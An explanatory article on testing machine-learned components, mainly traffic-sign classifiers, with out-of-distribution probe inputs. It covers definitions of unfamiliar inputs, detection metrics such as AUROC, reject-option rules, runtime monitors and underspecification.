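# Testing a learned component with inputs outside its training distribution

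## Learned components and what makes an input unfamiliar

A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing rules for it. The software that reads road signs in a car is usually a learned component, as is the part of an aircraft's landing system that estimates the runway's position from a camera image. Engineers mostly judge such a component by its score on data similar to its training data. A component can score well and still have serious faults, because the score measures performance only on the kinds of input in those data. One way to look for the remaining faults is to give the component inputs unlike anything in its training data and check whether it responds as it should. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD); "unfamiliar" means the same thing.

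### A traffic-sign classifier

A road-sign classifier for cars sold in Europe might receive a cropped picture of a sign and output one label from a fixed list. *Classification of Traffic Signs* describes a public collection of images that could be used to build it, with more than 80,000 images in 164 classes from Belgium, Croatia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels people gave the pictures. If we regard those pictures as a sample from a population, that population is the training distribution.

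To find out whether the network has learned anything beyond the training pictures themselves, engineers run a held-out test: they set part of the collection aside before training and measure accuracy on that part. The split needs care because several pictures can show the same sign. The documentation of an older German benchmark, *gtsrb dataset*, explains that its training images come in tracks of 30, each showing a single physical sign. If an engineer divided a track at random between the two parts, the held-out test would largely measure whether the network can recognize a sign from its training pictures, photographed a moment later.

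Along with its label the classifier outputs a confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the classifier outputs the first class with 94% confidence. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A picture that matches every class badly can therefore get the same confidence as a picture that matches one class well. The probabilities always sum to 1 across the listed classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these" unless the designers add a class for it.

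That design builds in what Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption, that the classes in the data are the only ones there are. A network trained on cats and dogs treats every picture as one or the other. The held-out test rests on a related assumption, that the pictures the network receives in service come from the same distribution as the training and test pictures. Both assumptions are false for a car on a public road. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, merged sign collections from around the world, reconciled their labels and ended up with 454 categories, so a classifier with 164 outputs has no correct answer for many real signs. They also note that networks trained in one region often do markedly worse in another, even on signs that nominally belong to the same category.

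The assumption can fail even when the data come from the same country. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) ran three existing sign-recognition systems on the continuous videos from which a benchmark's still images were taken. The systems' scores on a standard detection measure fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. The roads and signs were the same as in the benchmark, but the videos added motion blur, partly hidden signs and changing light. The benchmark scores had not indicated that performance would drop.

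### The parts of a probe test

A probe input is an unfamiliar input that a tester feeds in deliberately. A test built on one has four parts: the input, an expected response, an observed response, and a verdict based on comparing the two responses. For the European classifier, the input might be a photograph of a Chinese road sign with no European counterpart. The tester writes down in advance that the classifier should abstain, meaning it should decline to give an ordinary label. If the classifier then outputs "no overtaking" with 93% confidence, the verdict is a failure.

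An ordinary held-out test has the same four parts, but its expected response is always one of the listed classes, and somebody has already supplied it. With a probe, the tester has to work out the right response, which is not always abstention. For a stop sign under a light dusting of snow, the right response is presumably still "stop". The tester has to decide this before running the component, because almost any output can be made to look reasonable afterwards.

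Testing a component with unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting such inputs in service, though the two share most of their vocabulary. The tester chose the Chinese sign because it is unfamiliar, but on the road an OOD detector has to judge that from the picture alone. It computes a score for how unfamiliar the input is and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. A component without a detector can still undergo a probe test, though it will probably fail. Where a detector exists, probe inputs are the obvious way to test it. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes detection from OOD generalization, in which engineers try to make the network answer correctly despite the change. The snowy stop sign calls for generalization and the Chinese sign for detection.

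### Four signs and a map

Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on what it is compared with. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows the possible comparisons in a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could possibly meet. Within W, region C is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the manufacturer intends the system to work, such as particular countries, amounts of rain and speeds. Within C, region M is the part of the domain that the trained model covers. M is always smaller than C because nobody collects enough data to fill the whole domain. M also has gaps, labelled B, where the data were adequate but the model failed to learn from them.

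Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to illustrate the regions. If the vehicle was developed for the European market, a Chinese sign falls outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is in C but probably outside M. Their example for B is a sign that the model failed to learn because the engineers chose the training settings with the highest overall score, and those settings didn't work for that sign.

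Whether a sign seen through fog lies inside C depends on the fog limit in the design documents. Hodge and colleagues list fog thicker than the maximum anticipated at design time among the causes of shift, and a sign seen through such fog lies outside C. If the fog is within the limit but the training images were all taken in clear weather, the sign lies inside C and outside M. The picture may look much the same in both cases.

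The regions matter because their faults have different remedies. Collecting more data helps with the rare sign. Pictures of the unlearned sign were already in the training data, so the engineers have to change the model or the way they train it. For the Chinese sign, the system around the classifier needs some way to detect that it has left its domain. That remedy is unavailable for a car that its maker says can drive anywhere, because the classifier then has to handle every sign in the world. Hodge and colleagues in effect make this point when they set C equal to W for the highest level of driving automation.

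Two cases show that the boundaries of C and M depend on different things. A stop sign in Ohio is outside a European ODD, yet a close crop of it can look much like stop signs in the training data. A detector that works from the crop alone has little chance of detecting that the car is on the wrong continent, though a satellite position would show it. The unlearned sign is inside the training distribution, photographed many times and correctly labelled, but Hodge and colleagues still count it as OOD with respect to the model. In this usage, "OOD" describes what the model can do rather than the data.

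### Kinds of shift

The most common way of sorting unfamiliar inputs looks at whether the old labels still apply. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the definitions in a clean form. Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for its correct label. Under covariate shift the inputs change and the relation between input and label stays put:

$$P_{train}(x) \neq P_{test}(x), \qquad P_{train}(y \mid x) = P_{test}(y \mid x)$$

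Night-time pictures given to a classifier trained on daytime ones are an example, and so is the fogged sign. Under semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes that the training labels do not include, as with the Chinese sign.

Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" more broadly, to include what they call concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but the definition of a label changes. For example, if a country redefined an existing sign, the classifier's answer for that sign would become wrong even though the pictures were still familiar, and no detector that uses only the pictures could catch the change.

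Even the narrower distinction is less firm than the formulas suggest. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on two classes, "dog" and "vehicle", that is then shown a cat. The cat is nominally a new class, but the same training could just as well have produced a classifier of animals and vehicles, for which the cat is an unusual-looking animal with a valid label. The same problem arises with traffic signs. If the training data contain only speed limits of 30 and 50, a limit of 35 is a new class when each number has its own label, but a new appearance of a known class when all limits share the label "speed limit". The correct response therefore depends on how the labels are defined.

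Inputs also vary in how unfamiliar they are. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs barely resemble it. For the European classifier, a Chinese sign with the same outline and colours as a European one would be near-OOD, and a chest X-ray would be far-OOD. Valdenegro-Toro describes the difference as distance from the training data in the space of features that the network computes, and adds that the training data can have holes in the middle. An unfamiliar input can therefore fall in a gap within the training data, such as a breed missing from a collection of dog photographs, as well as beyond its edge.

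Benchmarks have drawn the near–far line in several ways. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard collection of detection tasks, defined near-OOD datasets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD datasets as also having an obvious covariate shift. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), used image content where possible. For a classifier of ten everyday categories such as airplanes, birds and trucks, pictures of bottles and apples count as near, and handwritten digits or patches of texture count as far. This approach failed for ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories are so diverse that almost any image resembles one of them. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. This is practical, but it makes the statement "detectors do worse on near-OOD inputs" true by construction for ImageNet, and a tester can't use it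 to judge a picture that no detector has yet processed.

### The dispute over the definition

Several authors object to treating the training distribution as a fixed reference against which a single input can be checked. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticize the usual definition, on which data are OOD when they come from a different distribution. Taken literally, this definition covers almost any test set. One with 51% night pictures comes from a different distribution than a training set with 50%, even if none of its pictures is strange. Farquhar and Gal worry that researchers who use the term in different senses will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They split the term into four types (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and supply a template for stating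 which shift a piece of work covers.

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the definition instead. They found, to their own surprise, that earlier work had no formal one, and proposed that a second distribution is OOD relative to a first when practically all of its probability lies where the first has practically none. In symbols, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1 there must be a region $R$ with

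$$P_{OOD}(R) > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_{ID}(R) < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } \epsilon > 0$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. This disposes of the 51% case. A picture of a car, set against a collection of labelled animals, comes out as OOD, as it should. But Zhang and colleagues also hold that a blurry photograph of a dog remains in-distribution, because "dog" is still its correct label, and it is hard to see how the formula delivers that. If every training photograph was sharp, blurry dogs had next to no probability in the training distribution either.

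In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, Valentin (2022) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications, because it is generally unclear which distribution to check a sample against. His example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from a camera image. Suppose an image has an eagle in the top left corner, and no training image contained an eagle. The training distribution could never have produced this image, yet everybody expects the network to estimate the position correctly, and nobody would want it to raise an alarm. Valentin argues that calling the image "close enough" to the training images has no clear meaning at the level of pixels without a great deal of human judgement or a very large dataset.

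The natural next move is to describe the intended distribution in words: all feasible pictures taken on approach to a runway, with a clear sky, at an altitude between 300 and 3,000 feet, and with the sun at least 20 minutes from dusk or dawn. Valentin gives two reasons why this fails. One can always add another condition, and nothing indicates when the description is complete. And a complete description would still guarantee little about performance, because any finite training set leaves parts of the described population uncovered. (Readers of Hodge and colleagues will recognize the part of C that lies outside M.)

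Valentin therefore defines the term by how the network would perform if it were trained many times, with different random starting points, slightly different settings or resampled data. An input is in-distribution if it has a true label, if the networks' stated uncertainties are very likely to be reliable for it, and if all the networks give close to the same prediction. Everything else is out-of-distribution. Under this definition, the eagle image is in-distribution, provided the networks agree on it and are right to be confident. A picture of a cat is out-of-distribution because it has no approach angle, and so no true label. Repeating the training makes the result depend on the data and the method rather than on one lucky network.

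Yang and colleagues describe a cruder version of this definition, used in several recent papers on failure detection: an image is in-distribution if the model classifies it correctly, and OOD if it does not. The argument for it is that someone who installs a runtime monitor, a part that watches the component in service and can reject its output, wants to stop wrong answers, whatever their cause. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* makes this case with experiments on popular image datasets. Good results at detecting OOD inputs can give a false impression of safety, and the monitor with the best results is not reliably the one that is best at catching errors.

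The performance-based definitions also have drawbacks. Under the blunt one, a Chinese sign counts as familiar if the network guesses it correctly by luck, and an ordinary German sign counts as unfamiliar if the network confuses two speed limits. Valentin's version is less prone to these errors, but networks can agree and still be wrong, as the thesis explains. Simple linear models trained on the same data will still agree on inputs far from that data while all making the same error. Checking whether stated uncertainties are reliable requires true labels, which a car on the road does not have.

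For testing, the main problem with defining "unfamiliar" as "the component gets it wrong" is that a tester has to choose probe inputs before running the component. The tester could not know which inputs were unfamiliar until the results were in, and the finding that the component fails on unfamiliar inputs would be true by definition. Defining unfamiliarity relative to data avoids this, as long as the tester names the reference, such as these 164 classes, these six countries, or pictures taken in clear weather. The test then measures performance separately. As Valentin's eagle illustrates, an input can be quite new in ways that don't matter to the task, and the expected response is then the same as for a familiar input.

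### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

When the component includes a detector, testers can check its verdict on each probe input and also measure two rates across a batch. The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. Both depend on a threshold that somebody has to choose. Suppose a detector gives each picture an unfamiliarity score between 0 and 1 and flags every picture that scores above the threshold. Five ordinary European signs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and four Chinese signs score 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.

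| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more Chinese signs but also raises more false alarms on European ones. To compare detectors without committing to a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic"). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The four Chinese and five European signs in the example form 20 pairs. The Chinese sign at 0.30 outscores three of the European signs, the one at 0.55 outscores four, and the other two outscore all five. The Chinese sign therefore scores higher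 in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) reports a test on the German traffic sign benchmark. Separate networks predict a sign's class, colour and shape, and a short list of rules specifies each class's colour and shape. The simplest detector built on those rules reached an AUROC above 0.86.

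A second common measure is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues count familiar inputs as positive, so the same measure would be the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The example has so few pictures that 95% has to mean all of them. The same detector then gets 40% under the first convention and 50% under the second, while its AUROC is 0.85 under both.

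None of these figures depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, but in service that frequency strongly affects what share of alarms are genuine. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, 20 of them unfamiliar, with the threshold at 0.50. The detector catches 15 of the 20 but also raises false alarms on about 2,000 of the others, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

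## What correct handling of an unfamiliar input looks like

A probe test needs an expected response, and for conventional software the tester can usually look it up. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, write the specification of an ordinary program as

$$S: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m \cup \{e\}$$

The program takes $n$ numbers and returns either $m$ numbers or $e$, the error behaviour its designers intend for invalid input. Such programs typically begin with a validity check, which sends valid inputs to code that processes them and invalid ones to code that reports the error. If a tester enters 31 February in a booking form, the form passes the test if it shows an error message instead of making a booking.

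Neural networks rarely have an equivalent of $e$. Their engineers start from examples of the intended behaviour instead of a specification, and a plain classifier has to name one of its classes whatever it receives. Dola and colleagues point out that training a network to reject invalid inputs doesn't fully restore the distinction, because nothing in the network's structure separates checking an input from processing it. Mishra and colleagues describe a sign recognizer with 41 classes that labelled a large blue direction board "direction" with 52% confidence. The board was laid out quite unlike the training examples, and they count the result as a failure. Somebody has to decide what should replace $e$ for a component like this.

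### The possible responses

The classifier itself can answer correctly despite the change, abstain, or give an answer and flag it as doubtful. The rest of the vehicle can ask a person for confirmation, switch to a more cautious mode, or hand over to a human driver or a backup system. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) lists several such measures for a system that has received a warning from its learned component. The system can switch to a less effective algorithm that engineers have already shown to be safe, reduce speed, ask the driver to take over, or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as pulling over and stopping.

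| Input | Classifier | Rest of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred stop sign | Answer if the sign is legible, otherwise abstain | Wait for the next pictures |
| Chinese sign with no European counterpart | Abstain and flag an unknown sign | Slow down, ask or hand over |
| Patch of noise with no sign in it | Abstain | Carry on, unless it keeps happening |
| Picture from a broken camera | Abstain and flag | Degrade or hand over |

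The rest of the system must be able to distinguish an abstention from a negative answer. Kläs and colleagues discuss a component that decides whether a picture contains a stop sign, where the dangerous failure is a confident report that there is no sign when there is one. If the rest of the car treats an abstention as "no stop sign", abstaining is just as dangerous.

A single picture may not be enough to choose between these responses. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) adds nine kinds of defect to the German traffic-sign pictures, including dirt on the sign and dirt on the camera lens as separate kinds. Dirt on a sign matters until the car has passed it, but dirt on the lens affects every picture until someone cleans the lens, so the car should slow down or hand over control even if the classifier correctly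 abstains each time. The system has to compare pictures over time to tell the two apart. Motion blur is often less of a problem, because the car may get a better picture of the same sign a moment later.

Information from outside the picture can help with the unknown sign. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: how well the model fits its task, the effect of poor input quality, and whether the system is within its intended scope. It suggests using GPS coordinates to check the scope, the same remedy as for the stop sign in Ohio.

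### Chow's rule

The choice between answering and abstaining depends on what each one costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the standard cost model to Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 100, handing over costs 5 and a correct label costs nothing. If the chance of error is $q$, answering costs $100q$ on average, while handing over costs 5 whatever $q$ is. Answering is cheaper when

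$$100q < 5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < 0.05$$

In general, the system should answer when the chance of error, $q$, is below the cost of handing over divided by the cost of a wrong label. The classifier can estimate $q$ as one minus its highest class probability. In the softmax example, the top probability is 0.936, so the estimated chance of error is 0.064. Answering would cost 6.4 on average and handing over costs 5, so the system should hand over. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of abstaining to $c$, and gives the same rule in the form of abstaining when the highest class probability is at most $1-c$. Here $c$ is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.95.

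A classifier that can decline to answer in this way is called a selective classifier. Engineers who can't quantify the costs can instead fix the share of inputs the classifier may reject and minimize the errors among those it accepts. This suits a company whose remote operators can handle only a limited number of requests an hour.

Chow's rule gives the best possible trade-off if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this fails when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help when the classifier is systematically too confident about some classes on familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs cause a different problem, because the correct label may not be on the classifier's list. If the classifier assigns the label "no overtaking" to a Chinese sign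 with 97% confidence, Chow's rule puts the expected cost of answering at 3 and accepts the label, but the true cost is 100 because every label on the list is wrong.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace the problem to confusing uncertainty about which listed label applies with uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. Confidence reflects the first kind. A classifier may be unsure how to label a familiar picture, such as a dog sitting in a car, and may have little doubt about the label for an unfamiliar one. The blue direction board was an easy case because 52% confidence is far below the 95% that the rule requires. But when Li, Lu and colleagues set the threshold so that 14 image models accepted 95% of familiar pictures, confidence-type scores also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

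### Adding a term for unfamiliarity

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) allows a classifier to reject an input either because it is too noisy to label accurately or because it comes from outside the training distribution. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out the best rule for when both kinds of input can occur, and proved that a confidence threshold can be arbitrarily bad at this task.

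Suppose a classifier has three known classes, and a fourth class appears in service. For one picture, the true probabilities are 0.33 for each known class and 0.01 for the new one. For another, they are 0.10 for each known class and 0.70 for the new one. The classifier can only divide its probability among the known classes, so it gives each one third in both cases. The second picture most likely shows the new class, but no confidence threshold can separate it from the first.

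The optimal rule keeps Chow's term and adds another. With the costs written separately, it says to reject when

$$c_w\left(1-\max_y P_{in}(y \mid x)\right) + c_u\,\frac{P_{out}(x)}{P_{in}(x)} > c_r$$

Here $c_w$ is the cost of a wrong label on a familiar input, $c_r$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input, and $c_u$ is the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, scaled by how often such inputs occur. The fraction is how many times more likely the input is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones. If no unfamiliar inputs occur, $c_u$ is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

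Suppose again that 20 signs in 10,000 are unfamiliar and that a wrong label costs 100 on any sign. Then $c_u$ is 100 × 20/9,980, or about 0.2. At 97% confidence the first term is 3, so the system should hand over once the fraction exceeds 10. At 99.9% confidence it should hand over once the fraction exceeds about 25. Very high confidence raises the fraction needed for a handover, but it can't rule one out.

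Nobody knows $P_{out}$, the distribution of inputs that the engineers didn't foresee, so Narasimhan and colleagues substitute a score from an existing OOD detector. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) had already combined confidence and unfamiliarity scores, but with a multiplicative formula that Narasimhan and colleagues show is not optimal in general. *SCOD* (2024) also concludes that the best strategy is the ordinary best classifier plus a selector linear in two scores.

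How well the combination works depends on the unfamiliarity score. Narasimhan and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and measured the combined risk of both kinds of mistake (lower is better) across different abstention rates. With house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures, the risk was 0.318 for plain confidence and 0.204 for one version of the new rule. With textures, the same version did worse than plain confidence, at 0.461 against 0.350. Another unfamiliarity score reduced the risk for textures to 0.241, but engineers could have chosen it for that reason only if they had known in advance to expect textures.

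### Learners that know what they know

Chow's rule takes the classifier's probabilities as given. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) instead defines a condition for learning algorithms. For each input, the algorithm must either give an output within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the correct one or return "I don't know". A single inaccurate output makes the run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$. After each "I don't know", the algorithm observes the correct output, possibly with noise. The number of "I don't know" responses must stay within a fixed bound, because otherwise an algorithm could meet the condition by never answering.

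Their first example is a program that learns the costs of roads. Each road has three known numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights for every road. The program has observed that a road with numbers (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It has never observed a road with (0, 1, 1), but those numbers are the first road's minus the second's, so the cost must be 2 whatever the weights are. The cost of a road with (0, 0, 1) could still be anything, so the program should return "I don't know". Both roads are new to the program, but in this framework it should abstain only when the data don't determine the answer.

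A general method works for any finite list of hypotheses if the observations contain no noise. The algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers when they all agree. When they disagree, it returns "I don't know", observes the correct output and deletes the hypotheses that got it wrong. This removes at least one hypothesis each time, so an algorithm that starts with $N$ hypotheses returns "I don't know" at most $N-1$ times. Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 10 regulars there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the algorithm returns "I don't know" at most 89 times. An algorithm that memorized the result for each group of regulars could return it 1,024 times.

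The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so it doesn't depend on any training distribution. That would be very useful for a road-sign classifier, but the conditions are hard to meet. The correct hypothesis has to be on the list, and the framework leaves open the case where it isn't. Valentin's networks have much the same weakness, since they can agree and still be wrong. The algorithm also needs to receive the correct output every time it abstains, and a car that abstains on a sign doesn't receive one.

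Requiring an algorithm never to be wrong can also make it answer "I don't know" very often. Consider rules of the form "all of these conditions hold" over $n$ yes-or-no variables. An algorithm that is allowed to guess can learn such a rule with at most $n+1$ mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may need to answer "I don't know" on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. With 40 variables, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers.

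### Novelty or error

Engineers disagree about whether a monitor should reject an unfamiliar input that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The argument for rejecting it is based on what a manufacturer can claim about safety. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues set a target of less than 0.002 for the chance that the component misses a stop sign without giving a warning. Engineers can test this for public roads in Germany with a representative sample of pictures. Outside that scope there are infinitely many possible inputs and no representative sample, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails every time. If 0.05% of uses fall outside the scope, these assumed failures make up a quarter of the failures the target permits.

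By this standard, a correct label outside the scope doesn't count, because nobody had grounds to rely on it, but a warning counts if engineers can show how often it occurs. The argument applies most directly to inputs outside the operational design domain. A foggy picture from within the domain may be unlike anything in the training data, but the safety claim still covers it, so the test sample should include such pictures.

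Guérin and colleagues take the opposite view in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023). They argue that a monitor should reject the classifier's wrong answers and accept its correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar, and call this "out-of-model-scope" detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard.

Guérin and colleagues tested whether detecting novelty is a good substitute for detecting errors. They used three image collections as familiar data, two of everyday objects and one of house numbers, and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar pictures. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar pictures, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew where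 every picture came from, which let them simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the networks' errors it caught.

In the 18 scenarios with new classes, a perfect OOD detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It missed only errors on familiar pictures, which it accepts by definition. In the scenarios with altered and attacked pictures, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the pictures lowered a network's accuracy by about 13%, but more than 80% of its answers were still correct, so a detector that flagged all of those pictures would mostly reject correct answers.

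The 93% figure probably overstates the value of OOD detection, because it depends on how common unfamiliar pictures are in the test. If a network gets 5% of familiar pictures wrong, and a test has as many pictures from new classes as familiar ones, a perfect OOD detector catches 20 of every 21 errors. If only 20 in 10,000 signs on a road are unfamiliar, the same network makes about 500 errors on familiar signs, and a perfect detector catches 20 of roughly 520 errors, or 4%.

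Guérin and colleagues compared six existing monitors. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar pictures. Engineers usually build such monitors from all the training pictures, including those the network misclassifies. When the researchers left out the misclassified ones, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, and 68% of its rejections were justified, the same as before.

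The same monitor can look very different under the two standards. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor for a German traffic-sign classifier that raises an alarm when the pattern of active neurons is unlike those recorded in training. In a test without distribution shift, it flagged 4.58% of signs, and the classifier was wrong about 54.54% of those. All of these flags are false alarms if the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, since the signs came from the training distribution, but more than half are successes if it is meant to catch errors.

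The main objection to Guérin and colleagues is that errors can't be observed in service. They argue that scoring a monitor on errors is easy because the datasets have labels, which is true in a laboratory. On the road nobody supplies the correct label, so the monitor has to infer errors from something it can measure, such as low confidence or unfamiliarity. Chow's 1970 paper partly addresses this by showing how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. But the calculation requires correct class probabilities, which the classifier doesn't have for a sign outside the listed classes. A labelled test also covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that the testers thought of.

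The reply weakens the error standard less than it may seem to. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that both camps build their monitors the same way, from the training data, and differ only in how they score them. A tester has labels for the probe inputs and can score errors directly, but can't assume that the monitor would catch the same share of errors in service.

For a Chinese sign with no European counterpart, both sides expect a rejection, because no available label is correct. They differ over the snowy stop sign. Li, Lu and colleagues note that many users would rather have a model that handles mild changes, such as pictures from a different hospital, than one that merely flags them. A workable compromise is to base the expected response on the operational design domain. If the domain includes light snow, the manufacturer has claimed that the system works in those conditions, so the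 expected response is "stop". If it excludes snow, the expected response is a flag, even if the predicted label is correct.

### Abstaining too often

A component that abstained on every input would pass every test in which abstention is the expected response. Testers therefore also need to include familiar inputs and altered inputs that still have a correct label. They should count an abstention on either kind as a failure unless the input is too poor to read. Developers of language models face a similar trade-off when they reward a model for declining to answer.

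Training a network to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on those that still have a correct answer. Li, Lu and colleagues trained one image classifier in the usual way and another with additional unrelated pictures, for which it had to give every class equal probability. The second was better at detecting most of the new classes in their tests, but its accuracy on altered pictures of the original classes was more than 10% lower.

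Asking for help too often can also cause trouble. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. In some cases the delayed replies added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote assistance handles each vehicle separately.

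In terms of Chow's rule, the penalty for handing over had risen. If it rises from 5 to 40 because every operator is busy, and the penalty for a wrong answer stays at 100, the system should answer whenever the chance of error is below 40%. A fixed threshold ignores this change, and unfamiliar inputs often arrive together because they share a cause. Waymo said it would give its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. The request for confirmation would probably have passed a test with one car at one dark signal.

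## Why the response to an unfamiliar input is evidence about the component

A failed probe test shows that a component responded wrongly to one odd input. Testers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, that the component has a fault that could also matter in service. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Many different functions, meaning complete rules for turning inputs into outputs, fit the familiar data equally well, and training can produce any of them.
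2. These functions give different outputs on some unfamiliar inputs.
3. If some of the functions are sound and others are faulty, the two groups will respond differently to some of those inputs.
4. A component's response to such an input is therefore evidence about which group it belongs to.

Ordinary test scores can hide faults. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a component with 99% accuracy may have severe faults within the remaining 1%, and that an average gives misreading a can on the street the same weight as misreading a pedestrian. Examining the errors could reveal such faults, but the four-step argument also covers faults that cause no extra errors on familiar data.

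### Functions that agree on familiar data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about equally good held-out scores. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everybody is susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference.

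Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. Setting $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ fits the counts, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. The model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 4.5% with the second. More counts from the same early weeks would not help anyone choose between the two pairs.

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, which leaves far more room for this kind of ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet pictures. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. The researchers compared the copies on ordinary held-out pictures and on heavily corrupted versions of them.

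| Pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

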